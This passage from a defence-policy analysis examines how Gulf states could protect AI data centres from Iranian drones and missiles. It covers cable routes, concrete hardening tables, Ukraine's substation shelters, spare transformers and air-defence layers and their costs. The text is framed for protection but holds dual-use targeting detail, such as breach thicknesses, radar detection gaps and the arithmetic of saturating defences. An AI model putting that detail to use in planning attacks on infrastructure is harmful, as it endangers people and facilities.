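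The effect on the wider internet would be limited. Jonathan Hjembo of the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography told CNN that the global network has vulnerabilities but no single points of failure, because operators have many alternative routes, Știrile ProTV reported. For a Gulf data centre, however, several of those alternatives may pass through the same two straits. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs considers a complete loss of connection unlikely, but warned that strikes on data centres and cables together could degrade services for weeks or months, because companies could not easily move their work to another country. The Vietnamese news site 24h relayed his remarks from *Responsible Statecraft* in *Iran đang nắm trong tay “quân bài quyền lực đáng sợ”*.

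Exposure to a failure of the cables under the Strait of Hormuz differs by country. The UAE has a coast on each side of the strait, and fibre laid overland within the country can reach the landing stations at Fujairah, on the ocean side. Saudi Arabia has coasts on both the Gulf and the Red Sea. Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have only Gulf coasts, so they depend on land connections through their neighbours when the Hormuz cables fail. A UAE network of ten data centres would still be vulnerable if all ten sent their foreign traffic through Fujairah.

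Experts cited by 24h recommend more land cables through Iraq and Turkey, which would avoid both straits. Each government on such a route can charge for transit or interrupt it. War can also cut the cables, and an earlier line from Jeddah through Amman and Damascus to Istanbul stopped working as a through route during the Syrian civil war. However, land cables are easier to reach for repair than seabed cables, and even an unreliable second route is valuable if it does not fail for the same reason as the first.

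Satellite links, the other common suggestion, can carry messages, payment authorisations and the commands engineers need to control a remote site, but they cannot replace the cables of a large data centre. Moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about 93 days over a satellite connection of one gigabit per second, and 22 hours over a fibre link of 100 gigabits per second. An operator should therefore copy bulk data abroad in peacetime and reserve satellite capacity for the latest changes.

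Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reported that Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection must extend beyond the data hall to "the substations, cable routes and subsea links" that keep it running. Operators also have to decide what should work when those links fail. A hospital or ministry in Abu Dhabi could keep using an AI model stored nearby, as long as the login system and software licences did not depend on a server in America. Foreign customers renting the same chips would lose access. If a government moved all its services abroad to escape drones, its own citizens might be unable to reach them after a cable attack, so it also needs a reduced version at home.

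Large volumes of data can also be carried abroad on portable storage devices instead of being sent over cables. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to be stored abroad. Amazon then supplied portable devices that helped Ukraine move about 10 petabytes of data to Amazon's cloud. A Gulf state could keep similar devices ready and rehearse the transfer, but it would have to load them while the data centre still had power.

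## Hardened buildings, power and cooling

Hardening means changing a building and its power and cooling so that a strike does less damage. It matters most for sites whose location is already fixed, such as Stargate UAE. It also helps against near misses like the one that disabled an Amazon zone in Bahrain.

The best evidence on what hardening achieves comes from Ukraine, where Russia has attacked the power grid on a large scale since October 2022. In 2025 it attacked energy sites 4,500 times, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to Ukrainian government figures in the International Energy Agency's *Energy System Resilience* (2026). Data centres get their electricity through the same kinds of transformers and switchgear that Ukraine has been protecting.

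### What each barrier stops

The choice of barrier depends mainly on how much explosive it must withstand. A small quadcopter carries a few kilograms at most. Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven attack drone, carries about 40 to 50 kg, and 112.ua's *Protection of Ukraine's energy system* (2025) mentions drones carrying 90 kg. Ballistic missiles of Iran's Fateh-110 family carry roughly 500 kg, and Iran claims 1,500 kg for its Khorramshahr-4.

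A net over a transformer can catch a small drone or set off its charge a few metres away. A Shahed weighs about 200 kg and will tear through most nets, although the contact may trigger its fuse early. 112.ua, citing another website, described a Ukrainian case in which a drone damaged the net but the concrete behind it held.

Earth banks, sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stones) stop fragments from an explosion nearby. Fragments are a serious danger to a transformer because a small hole can cause the tonnes of oil inside to leak or catch fire. These barriers protect only the sides, so a drone that dives from above can still hit the equipment.

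Distance also helps, because blast weakens quickly as it spreads. Two explosive charges of mass *W*₁ and *W*₂ produce the same peak pressure at distances *R*₁ and *R*₂ when

*R*₂ = *R*₁ × (*W*₂/*W*₁)^(1/3).

A wall 10 metres from a 50 kg explosion therefore faces the same peak pressure as a wall 21.5 metres from a 500 kg explosion. The pressure from the larger charge lasts longer, so the second wall would still sustain more damage.

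A weapon that explodes against a wall is much harder to stop. Morishita and colleagues (2000), in *Damage of reinforced concrete slabs subjected to contact detonations*, set off charges touching slabs of different thicknesses. The explosion broke through when the thickness in metres was less than about 0.2 times the cube root of the explosive mass in kilograms. Up to about 0.36 times the cube root, the slab held but pieces of concrete flew off the far side, which engineers call spalling. Applied to the weapons above, these limits give:

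| Explosive in contact with the wall | Thickness that prevents a breach | Thickness that prevents spalling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |
| 90 kg | 0.9 m | 1.6 m |
| 500 kg | 1.6 m | 2.9 m |
| 1,500 kg | 2.3 m | 4.1 m |

These are rough estimates, because the tests used far smaller charges. The figures for the two largest charges are probably too low for a ballistic missile, which arrives at several times the speed of sound and can penetrate the concrete before it explodes. Repeated hits on one spot would also wear away a wall that could survive a single hit.

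Many buildings considered blast-resistant are much thinner than these thicknesses. The safe rooms in Israeli apartments typically have concrete walls 20 to 40 cm thick, which protect against blast and fragments. In June 2025 an Iranian ballistic missile hit a building in Petah Tikva directly and killed people inside such rooms. A data hall with similar walls would be well protected against debris from an interception but not against a direct hit by a Shahed.

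### Equipment that needs open air

A data centre's servers depend on transformers, generators and cooling units outside, which are often more vulnerable than the servers themselves. Transformers are the easiest of these to protect. A large transformer turns about 0.5% of the power passing through it into heat, so transformers supplying 200 MW give off around 1 MW. Builders can put them in a concrete shelter and remove that heat through shielded openings.

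Cooling units cannot go in a closed shelter because they have to release the heat of the whole data centre, about 200 MW in this example, plus the heat from their own compressors. Builders can put walls around them at a distance and steel mesh overhead, as long as air can still flow. Operators can protect cooling better by dividing the units into several groups, far enough apart that one explosion cannot disable them all, and by installing more units than the site needs. Ukraine's efforts to protect its grid offer little guidance on cooling because a substation has no cooling load on this scale.

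Without cooling, densely packed AI servers overheat within minutes. A tank of chilled water can keep them cool during a short interruption. About 4,300 cubic metres would cool a 200 MW site for 15 minutes if the water warms by 10°C. That is enough time to save a partly trained model and shut down safely, but not to keep running until the cooling is repaired.

Generators need air too, but they can stand in separate concrete bays with protected intakes and exhausts. Their fuel is a greater risk. At about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, generators supplying 200 MW burn 50,000 litres of diesel an hour, or 2.4 million litres in two days. Operators can bury the tanks or spread them around the site, with low walls to contain leaks. Even then, a site that stores two days of fuel needs tanker lorries to keep arriving during an attack.

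### Separate supplies and fire zones

Data centre engineers use the letter N for the equipment a site needs to run at full load. An N+1 site has one spare unit, and a 2N site has two complete sets. In a site built to survive attack, the two sets are far enough apart that one explosion cannot disable both. Each has its own transformer yard, switch room and cable route, and the two power lines come from different substations and enter on opposite sides of the building. The cooling pipes need the same separation, with valves that let engineers isolate a broken section before it drains the rest. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) recommends power and cooling that can keep a site running through partial disruption, as well as earth banks, concealment and clearing nearby terrain that could hide an approaching weapon.

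Burying the power lines removes the exposed pylons outside the fence. It also suits the Gulf's climate, because grid operators have to reduce the load on overhead lines in hot weather, and the IEA notes that underground cables avoid this. However, engineers need longer to find and repair a fault in a buried cable.

Fire zoning divides a building into compartments with walls and doors that resist fire for a set time. Batteries, transformers and fuel belong in separate compartments from the servers. Each compartment also needs its own power switch. After the first strike in the UAE, firefighters cut power to the whole building. They may not need to do this if the operator can switch off one hall completely and has rehearsed it with the fire service.

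Many data centres put out fires with gas, which does not harm electronics. If a strike opens a wall, the gas escapes and firefighters have to use water. A hardened site therefore also needs drains, raised equipment and barriers that keep water out of the next hall.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

Ukraine has three levels of protection for its grid. Level 1 consists of sandbags, gabions and similar barriers against debris and near misses. Level 2 puts a concrete structure around a transformer to withstand a direct drone hit. Level 3 was meant to stop individual missiles by using a much larger structure or putting the equipment underground. A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so Ukraine reserved the two higher levels for the equipment hardest to replace.

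Level 3 protection costs far more than Level 2. The state restoration agency signed contracts worth 19.3 billion hryvnias for Level 2 work at 22 substations and 98.26 billion for Level 3, according to a parliamentary commission cited in Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025). At about 42 hryvnias to the dollar, that is $460 million and $2.3 billion. Work on most of the Level 3 structures stopped in 2024 because foreign partners did not want to pay for an untested design. By October 2025 none of them was complete, although the agency had spent at least 16 billion hryvnias on them.

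Prices for Level 2 also varied widely. Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias (about $2.9 million) to protect one transformer, while the restoration agency reportedly paid between 200 and 500 million. The parliamentary commission judged that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level. Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine’s energy facilities is incomplete* (2025) reports that state auditors found contracts awarded without open bidding, inexperienced contractors and inflated prices. At the end of 2024, the drone defences in the agency's programme were less than 75% ready and the missile defences less than 25%.

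Completed Level 2 shelters have a good record. The parliamentary commission found only one case up to October 2025 in which a missile broke through a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost at sites with unfinished shelters. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the agency's head, said some protected sites had taken up to 12 direct Shahed hits in a day (NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations, plans protection for 120 more* (2026)). Energy minister Denys Shmyhal put the highest number at 20, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*.

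Both men are responsible for the programme they praise, but an outside expert supports them. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* reports that Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs an energy research centre in Kyiv, visited a protected site that six Shaheds had attacked overnight and found it still working in the morning. The IEA reports a more modest benefit, with Levels 1 and 2 reducing the damage from indirect hits by about half in tests.

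Shmyhal also argued that a shelter costs less than one Patriot interceptor missile, which he priced at about $3 million. This is barely true at Ukrenergo's average price for a shelter, but not at the restoration agency's. More importantly, Patriot interceptors can stop ballistic missiles, whereas Level 2 shelters mainly protect against drones and fragments. But a shelter can withstand many attacks, while an interceptor works only once.

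In November 2026 Shmyhal said that Ukraine had 235 Level 2 structures and that a ballistic missile had struck a site with this protection only once in six months, according to UA.News' *In the past six months, only one instance of a ballistic attack*. Because that figure only counts strikes, it is little evidence of whether the concrete can stop a missile. Russia may have chosen other targets. Ukrenergo's head, Vitalii Zaichenko, said in October that Russia had shifted its attacks from substations and power stations to high-voltage lines (Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii* (2026)).

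Russia also continues to attack substations. On 20 November it struck the largest one in western Ukraine, and nuclear power stations had to reduce their output, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*. Earlier that month, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used but that grid damage was still causing shortages, Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* reported. A Gulf data centre with well-protected transformers could likewise lose power if an attack brought down the power lines that supply it.

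Ukraine had to add most of its protection to working substations. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo completes 1st stage of passive protection for critical equipment* (2025), engineers must switch equipment off while they build around it, so they cannot work on a whole site at once. The restoration agency took two years to protect 46 items at 22 substations. The Gulf states can avoid much of this delay at campuses that are still planned or under construction. Stargate's first 200 MW is due by the end of 2026, so little time is left to make cheap changes there.

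### Underground and mountain sites

Kharchenko opposes Level 3 protection for substations because it costs three to four times as much as the equipment inside, and he would buy spare equipment instead. The same comparison could favour stronger protection for AI servers. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion for 1 GW, a 200 MW section costs $6 billion, much of it for chips. A structure costing a few hundred million dollars would be a small fraction of the value it protected. But a data hall covers far more ground than a transformer, and Ukraine never finished a Level 3 structure that could show whether the design works.

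Ukraine has also begun burying substations. Zaichenko said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026) that one was complete and a second was under way, each costing tens of millions of dollars. Ukrenergo has nearly 100 important substations and cannot afford to bury them all. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that the regional authorities in Zaporizhzhia are burying equipment at two more substations.

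UAE officials are considering keeping their most sensitive data, such as the military's, in the country's mountains, which are in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Reuters did not report that officials had chosen a site (The Straits Times). Rock tens of metres thick would probably protect servers from every missile Iran is known to have. The American GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres of earth, but it weighs over 13 tonnes and needs a heavy bomber, and Iran has nothing comparable.

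Several companies already run data centres underground. Pionen, a former civil defence bunker in Stockholm, lies under about 30 metres of granite and has roughly 1.5 MW of backup power. Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former mine beside a fjord, and its operator advertises room for about 200 MW. Pionen is far too small to be a model for an AI campus. Lefdal is closer in size, but it relies on cold seawater for cooling.

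Removing the heat is the main difficulty in the Gulf. If air carried 200 MW of heat out of a mountain site and warmed by 15°C, the site would need about 12,000 cubic metres of air per second. At 10 metres per second, the exhaust shaft would need to be about 35 metres on each side, and the intake would be just as large. Attackers could easily find openings of that size, which would also be hard to protect.

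Water carries heat much more efficiently. If the water warms by 10°C, the same site needs about 4.8 cubic metres per second, which would fit through a pipe less than two metres wide. The heat must still be released outside the mountain. Cooling towers there would evaporate around 7,200 cubic metres of water a day, and an attacker could destroy them without touching the servers.

A site in Fujairah could use seawater for cooling instead. In summer, the surface of the Gulf of Oman is above 30°C, much warmer than a Norwegian fjord. That may still be cool enough for the newest AI hardware, because Nvidia says its Vera Rubin systems can run on cooling water at 45°C. But the coastal pumps and intake would need protection, and an oil slick could block the intake even if no weapon hit it.

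The entrances, cable ducts and generator exhausts are also vulnerable. In June 2025 American strikes hit the tunnel entrances at Iran's nuclear site in Isfahan. Such strikes can cut off what is inside without destroying it. A mountain data centre needs several entrances on different slopes, and enough fuel and supplies inside to last until engineers can clear a blocked entrance. Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so air defences there would have less warning.

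All of this is easier for a small site. A 5 MW facility produces one fortieth of the heat of a 200 MW hall and could hold government records, encryption keys and copies of important AI models. Mountain sites are therefore reasonable for the most sensitive data but unpromising for the rest of a 5 GW campus.

### Spare parts and repair

Any barrier can fail, so the length of an outage also depends on how quickly engineers can replace damaged equipment. Ukraine found that standard equipment mattered more than money. Ready-made mobile substations and transformers with standard connections can cut a repair from weeks to days, according to DiXi Group's *Holding the Grid* (2026). A custom-built part can delay the whole repair until the factory makes a replacement.

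Large transformers are the hardest equipment to replace. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Gulf buyers compete for transformers from many of the same factories, though a wealthy government may be able to pay for an earlier place in the queue. Chillers usually take months to replace, but a strike could destroy dozens at once.

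Holding spare transformers makes financial sense. If a $6 billion section of a campus lasts five years, it loses about $3.3 million of its value each day it sits idle. A large transformer costs several million dollars, so a spare pays for itself if it prevents a few idle days. This estimate is rough because buildings last longer than chips, but without a spare the delay would probably be more than two years.

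The closure of the Strait of Hormuz makes early purchases more important. A large transformer can weigh more than 200 tonnes, too much for ordinary cargo aircraft, and usually travels by ship. The UAE can still receive heavy equipment at Fujairah and Khor Fakkan on its ocean coast, and Saudi Arabia can use its Red Sea ports. Equipment for Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait has to travel a long way by road through a neighbouring country, on special trailers and over bridges that can bear the load. The Houthis could also attack ships on the Red Sea route.

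A shared Gulf stockpile would reduce the number of spares each state has to buy, but the states' grids differ. Saudi Arabia's runs at 60 hertz, with main lines at 380 kilovolts, while its neighbours use 50 hertz and mostly 400 kilovolts. Ukraine faced a similar problem because its specifications differed from those of most European countries. The power company DTEK now obtains new equipment from Turkey as well as from Ukrainian factories, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Reporter's notebook* (2026). Gulf states could agree on a few standard transformer designs for new campuses before ordering. They should store the spares away from the sites, because one strike could otherwise destroy both a transformer and its replacement.

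Repairs also need trained staff, and Ukraine's critical infrastructure lacks 25 to 30% of the staff it needs, according to interviews for a Green Deal Ukraine report summarised in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (2026). The IEA recommends keeping repair skills in-house because outside contractors may not be available in a crisis. Gulf data centres depend heavily on foreign engineers and manufacturers' specialists, some of whom would probably leave or be unable to travel during a war. Operators can train local crews in advance and keep manuals, tools and control software on site.

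Russia has also struck some targets twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews and limits what hardening alone can achieve. At one DTEK power station, workers spend part of each day walking to and from shelters, and a single attack can undo months of repairs. UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026) reports that some of the company's grid facilities have needed repairs dozens of times. A Gulf operator should therefore build shelters for its repair crews and plan for attacks on the replacement transformer as well.

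## Air defence around data centres

Air defence aims to destroy or divert drones and missiles before they reach a data centre, whose walls and shelters may not stop them. Point defence protects one site, while area defence covers a city or a country. When the war began, the Gulf states had area defences for their cities, ports and air bases, but Soliman notes that nobody had designed them for huge AI campuses.

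### Warning time

Defenders have to detect a weapon early enough to act. A ballistic missile climbs high, so a large radar can see it from hundreds of kilometres away, but it arrives quickly. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank JINSA, says Iranian missiles reach Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the UAE in three to ten minutes, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for Israel.

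Drones are slower but fly low, where the curve of the Earth hides them. A radar at height *h*₁ can see a drone at height *h*₂ (both in metres) no further away than

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres.

A radar on a 10-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it is 42 kilometres away. A Shahed covers that distance in about 14 minutes, and a cruise missile in about three. The warning time is often shorter, because a small drone reflects little of the radar's signal and buildings can block the signal.

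Iran also attacked radars, hitting an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and another missile-defence radar in Jordan. Cicurel thinks drones could reach several such sites because radars built to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect a low-flying Shahed. A data centre can fill part of this gap with its own small radars, cameras and microphones. Ukraine tracks Shaheds with thousands of pole-mounted microphones that cost a few hundred dollars each.

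### What each layer can stop

Jamming is the cheapest way to stop a drone. A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the pilot's control link or satellite navigation signals. Blocking the control link works well against small quadcopters. It has no effect on a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable back to its pilot, or on a standard Shahed, which flies to preset coordinates.

The Shahed uses satellites to correct its course. Without them it relies on motion sensors, whose error grows with distance. If the error were 1% of the distance flown, a drone would drift about 100 metres off course under a jammer with a range of 10 kilometres, which may not be enough to miss a large data hall. Jamming over 100 kilometres would make it drift a kilometre but would also disrupt aircraft and ships across that area. Even then, a drone aimed at the middle of a campus five kilometres wide would land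 inside the fence.

Automatic cannon can hit drones up to about 4 kilometres away with shells that release a cloud of metal pellets. Interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses in large numbers, chase Shahed attack drones and ram them or explode beside them. Short-range missiles reach further than cannon and can also stop cruise missiles. Ballistic missiles generally need faster interceptors and more powerful radars. The American Patriot system hits them near the end of their descent, and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) hits them higher up, sometimes above the atmosphere.

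| Defence | What it can stop | Main gap | Approximate cost per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Small drones, some Shaheds | Fibre-optic drones, missiles | Almost nothing |
| Cannon | Drones, some cruise missiles | Range of a few kilometres | Thousands of dollars |
| Interceptor drone | Shaheds | Jet-powered drones, missiles | $2,000–5,000 |
| Coyote (small missile) | Drones | Ballistic missiles | $100,000 |
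| Iron Dome | Drones, rockets, some cruise missiles | Most ballistic missiles | $40,000–100,000 |
| NASAMS | Drones, cruise missiles, aircraft | Ballistic missiles | $1 million or more |
| M-SAM II | Aircraft, shorter-range ballistic missiles | Small protected area | $1 million |
| Patriot PAC-3 | Ballistic and cruise missiles | Cost and limited stocks | $4 million |
| THAAD | Ballistic missiles | Drones, cruise missiles | $12–15 million |

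These prices come from military budgets and press estimates, and exclude radars, launchers and crews.

### The systems in the Gulf

Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all operate Patriot. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have THAAD, and the UAE has used the South Korean M-SAM, according to Ralph Savelsberg, a missile-defence specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026). Cicurel adds the Russian Pantsir, the Norwegian-American NASAMS, the Israeli Barak-8 and fighter aircraft as defences against drones and cruise missiles.

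The UAE also received an Israeli Iron Dome system, with Israeli soldiers to run it. The system intercepted at least one Iranian missile on 4 May, according to a CNN source cited in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026).

Complete batteries cost far more than single shots. Before the war, Saudi Arabia agreed to pay $3.2 billion for ten M-SAM II batteries, or $320 million each. The closest system to a ready-made point defence for a data centre is the American FS-LIDS, which combines radar, cameras, jamming and Coyote interceptors. In 2022 the United States approved the sale of ten systems to Qatar, with 200 interceptors, for up to $1 billion. At that price, defending each site with one system would cost up to $100 million and provide only 20 interceptors.

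### The interception record

The most widely applicable figures for the war come from Soliman, who writes that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 hit something, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. He treats the rest as intercepted, which gives interception rates of about 93% for missiles and 95% for drones. But some of those weapons missed without being intercepted. The UAE intercepted 175 of the first 189 ballistic missiles it detected, while 13 fell into the sea and one landed on its territory, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran’s drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026).

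Soliman uses these totals to judge Gulf defences, but does not name their source or the countries they cover. They almost certainly include Israel, because the Gulf figures alone fall far short of Soliman's 2,201 missiles. NBC News counted at least 1,372 missile attacks on the Gulf states in the first month. Breaking Defense reports that Iran fired about 650 medium-range missiles at Israel, and Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* (2026) lists 166 missiles aimed at Jordan. These add up to 2,188, within 1% of Soliman's total, though the close match is partly luck because the three counts cover different periods.

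JINSA may be the source, since it published running totals throughout the war. In March it had already counted about 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones fired at more than a dozen countries, including about 1,000 missiles and over 3,000 drones aimed at the Gulf.

The totals also combine very different targets, including air bases, airports, oil facilities and cities, and none lists attacks on data centres separately. The mix of weapons varied by country. By 30 March, Qatar had reported 206 ballistic missiles and 93 drone attacks, while Saudi Arabia had reported at least 52 missiles and 1,006 drones, according to TRT World. On that record, a campus in Qatar has a greater need for missile defence, and one in Saudi Arabia for drone defence.

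Interception rates varied as well. Al Arabiya reported that by 4 March the UAE had stopped 876 of 941 drones, or 93%, but Qatar had stopped only 24 of 39, or 62%. The Qatari sample is small, and some of the other 15 drones may have crashed harmlessly. Attacks on ships succeeded much more often, with 14 of 26 known projectiles fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz hitting their targets, according to Cicurel.

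Nobody outside the Gulf governments has fully checked their interception figures. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the rates as unverified by the United States but consistent with Ukraine's results when Ukraine has enough interceptors. After 10 March the UAE defence ministry stopped separating interceptions from impacts and reported only how many weapons it had "engaged", according to the defence publisher Janes. Any count of hits in the UAE after that date therefore depends on other evidence, such as press reports and satellite images, and probably misses some.

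Later official counts mostly list successes. In June the GCC's top official said Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Armed Forces honoured* (2026) gives the UAE's latest figures, which are 2,875 drones, 705 ballistic missiles and 37 cruise missiles intercepted as of 9 November. Washington Examiner's *UAE says it intercepted 15 Iranian missiles in first major ceasefire violation* (2026) gives the totals on 4 May as 2,260, 549 and 29. If both counts began with the war, the UAE intercepted 779 more weapons in the following six months. Neither count includes the weapons that were not intercepted.

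A more informative recent count covers Saudi Arabia. The National's *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026) reports that Saudi forces intercepted 252 of at least 278 missiles and drones fired from Yemen and Iraq between 27 June and 27 November. The other 26, mostly drones, hit the ground directly. The figures come from Project Aurorah, a monitoring group founded by Nawaf Obaid, who has advised Saudi officials. Because 252 and 26 add up to exactly 278, the count apparently leaves out weapons that fell harmlessly, which makes it a stricter measure than Soliman's. It also covers a much lighter attack, averaging fewer than two weapons a day.

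Early in the war, Iran spread its fire over many countries, and Cicurel argues that this kept it from consistently overpowering any one of them. American and Israeli strikes on its launchers also helped the defenders, cutting its ballistic missile fire from over 430 missiles on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week. A campaign against a handful of AI campuses could be far more concentrated.

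### Why a 95% rate does not make a site safe

A 95% interception rate means that one drone in 20 gets through, and a data centre can lose power after a single hit. If the defences stop each drone independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drones reaches the site is

1 − *p*ⁿ.

If air defences have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% for ten drones and 92% for 50. A second layer that stops 80% of the remaining drones cuts the share that gets through from 5% to 1%.

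| Drones aimed at the site | Average number getting through, one layer | Chance of at least one, one layer | Chance of at least one, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 63.4% |

The defences would have to stop about 99.9% of drones to keep the chance of any hit from a 50-drone attack below 5%. No Gulf state has shown that it can do this over a long campaign. The second layer is still very valuable because it reduces the average number of hits from 2.5 to 0.5, and a site with separate power supplies and cooling groups may survive one hit.

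The calculation assumes that the fate of one drone does not affect the next, which is doubtful in a large attack. A cannon with a range of 4 kilometres has about 80 seconds to fire at an approaching Shahed. If it needs ten seconds for each drone, it can engage eight. If 20 arrive together, 12 get past that gun even if it never misses. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour would cross the same distance in 29 seconds, leaving time to engage two or three.

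Interceptors also run out. A Patriot launcher holds up to 12 of the newest PAC-3 missiles, and a battery with six launchers holds up to 72. Crews often fire two at each incoming missile, so the battery could engage 36 before reloading. Iran launched 137 ballistic missiles at the UAE on 28 February alone, according to Emirati figures reported by Janes. Firing two interceptors at each would have emptied almost four such batteries.

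Damage to a radar can weaken every later interception. Suppose that the defences stop 99% of drones in nine raids out of ten, but only 59% in the tenth, because a radar has failed or interceptor stocks are low. The average is 95%. Compared with defences that stop 95% of drones in every raid, the chance that at least one drone in a raid of ten gets through is lower (19% instead of 40%), but the chance that four or more get through is much higher (6.4% instead of 0.1%). A high average interception rate can therefore hide a serious risk of losing a whole site in one night.

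Iran has good reason to seek out such nights. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, expects future attacks to combine masses of cheap drones, jet-powered drones sent against air defences, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. In July, *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) already described strikes that mixed drones with advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors were running short. On 15 November the IRGC claimed to have sent six drones against an American air-defence radar in Bahrain, according to Gulf News' *Middle East war*. Neither the American nor the Bahraini government immediately confirmed a hit.

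Ballistic missiles with cluster warheads are harder to defend against because they release many small bombs during the descent. A defence that does not intercept the missile before then faces dozens of targets. Breaking Defense notes that such warheads are particularly effective against soft targets like radars and parked aircraft. Rooftop cooling units and transformers are similarly exposed, although Iran has sometimes scattered the bombs over areas several miles long, too widely to hit any particular building reliably.

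### The cost of an interception

Estimates of a Shahed drone's cost usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, 50 Shaheds cost $1.75 million. Firing two $4 million Patriot missiles at each would cost $400 million, about 230 times as much. Firing three $5,000 interceptor drones at each would cost only $750,000. Cheap interceptors can give the defender the cost advantage if they are in the right place and hit their targets.

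In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. The drones that hit Gulf targets from Iran probably cost several times more. A $5,000 drone would usually have to take off nearby, perhaps from a boat or from inside the country. It might disable a transformer or set a building on fire, but it could not destroy a whole campus.

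A Patriot missile costs far more than a Shahed drone, but Savelsberg points out that it may cost less than the damage the drone would do. By the rough estimate used for spare transformers, an idle 200 MW section of an AI campus loses about $3.3 million of its value a day, so one Patriot missile would pay for itself if it prevented an outage of a day and a half.

The supply of interceptors is the more serious limit. By 30 March the Gulf states had used at least 2,400, approaching their known pre-war stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which makes the newest Patriot interceptor, delivered about 620 to all its customers in 2025. At that rate, 2,400 would take almost four years to produce, though not every interceptor the Gulf states fired was a Patriot.

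American interceptor stocks cannot easily fill the gap. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* estimates that the United States has fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors, and finds no good alternative to either for stopping ballistic missiles. Estimates of how much of its THAAD stock the United States used in the Iran war range from more than half to as much as 80%, the figure in the Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026). The Pentagon is now spending $35 billion to restock.

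Even a rich state that fires a Patriot at a drone has one fewer for the next ballistic missile. Buying cheap drone defences for data centres would help save the expensive interceptors for the weapons that only they can stop.

### Defending a site or defending a country

Soliman describes two ways for the Gulf states to extend their air defences to data centres. They could put dedicated defences around each large group of data centres, or protect the centres through the national system, as they do hospitals and power grids. He thinks the national approach could cost more, since a country is harder to defend than a few sites, and could be riskier if its coverage has gaps.

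The attacks on Amazon are the best evidence for point defence. Area defences stopped 93% of the drones the UAE detected in the first days of the war, but two that got through hit Amazon's buildings. A cannon or a few interceptor drones at each site would have given defenders a last chance to stop them. Dedicated defences also remain at the site in a crisis, whereas a national commander with too few interceptors may choose to protect an air base or a desalination plant first.

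Point defence is affordable for a large campus but expensive for a small site. A $100 million system would add 0.3% to the cost of Stargate UAE. At the same price per megawatt, a 50 MW data centre would cost $1.5 billion, and the system would add almost 7%. Spreading data centres across more sites raises the total cost of defence because each new site needs its own radar, weapons and crew. Smaller sites may have to make do with nets and a few cheap interceptors, or share a defence system with a neighbouring port or power station.

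The size of a campus affects where the weapons need to be. The single campus originally planned for Abu Dhabi would be about 5.1 kilometres on each side if square. A cannon in the middle with a range of 4 kilometres would reach less than 1.5 kilometres beyond the nearest fence, leaving under 30 seconds to stop a Shahed before it crossed the boundary. The guns would therefore need to be near the edges or outside them, on land the campus operator may not own.

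There is also a strong case for area defence, because an attacker who finds a campus well defended can instead hit the distant power stations, substations, water plants and cable landing stations that it depends on. Staff also need somewhere safe to live. Patriot and THAAD protect much more than one building, and a government can move them as the threat changes. Few governments would reserve scarce Patriot batteries for a commercial site while a nearby city had none.

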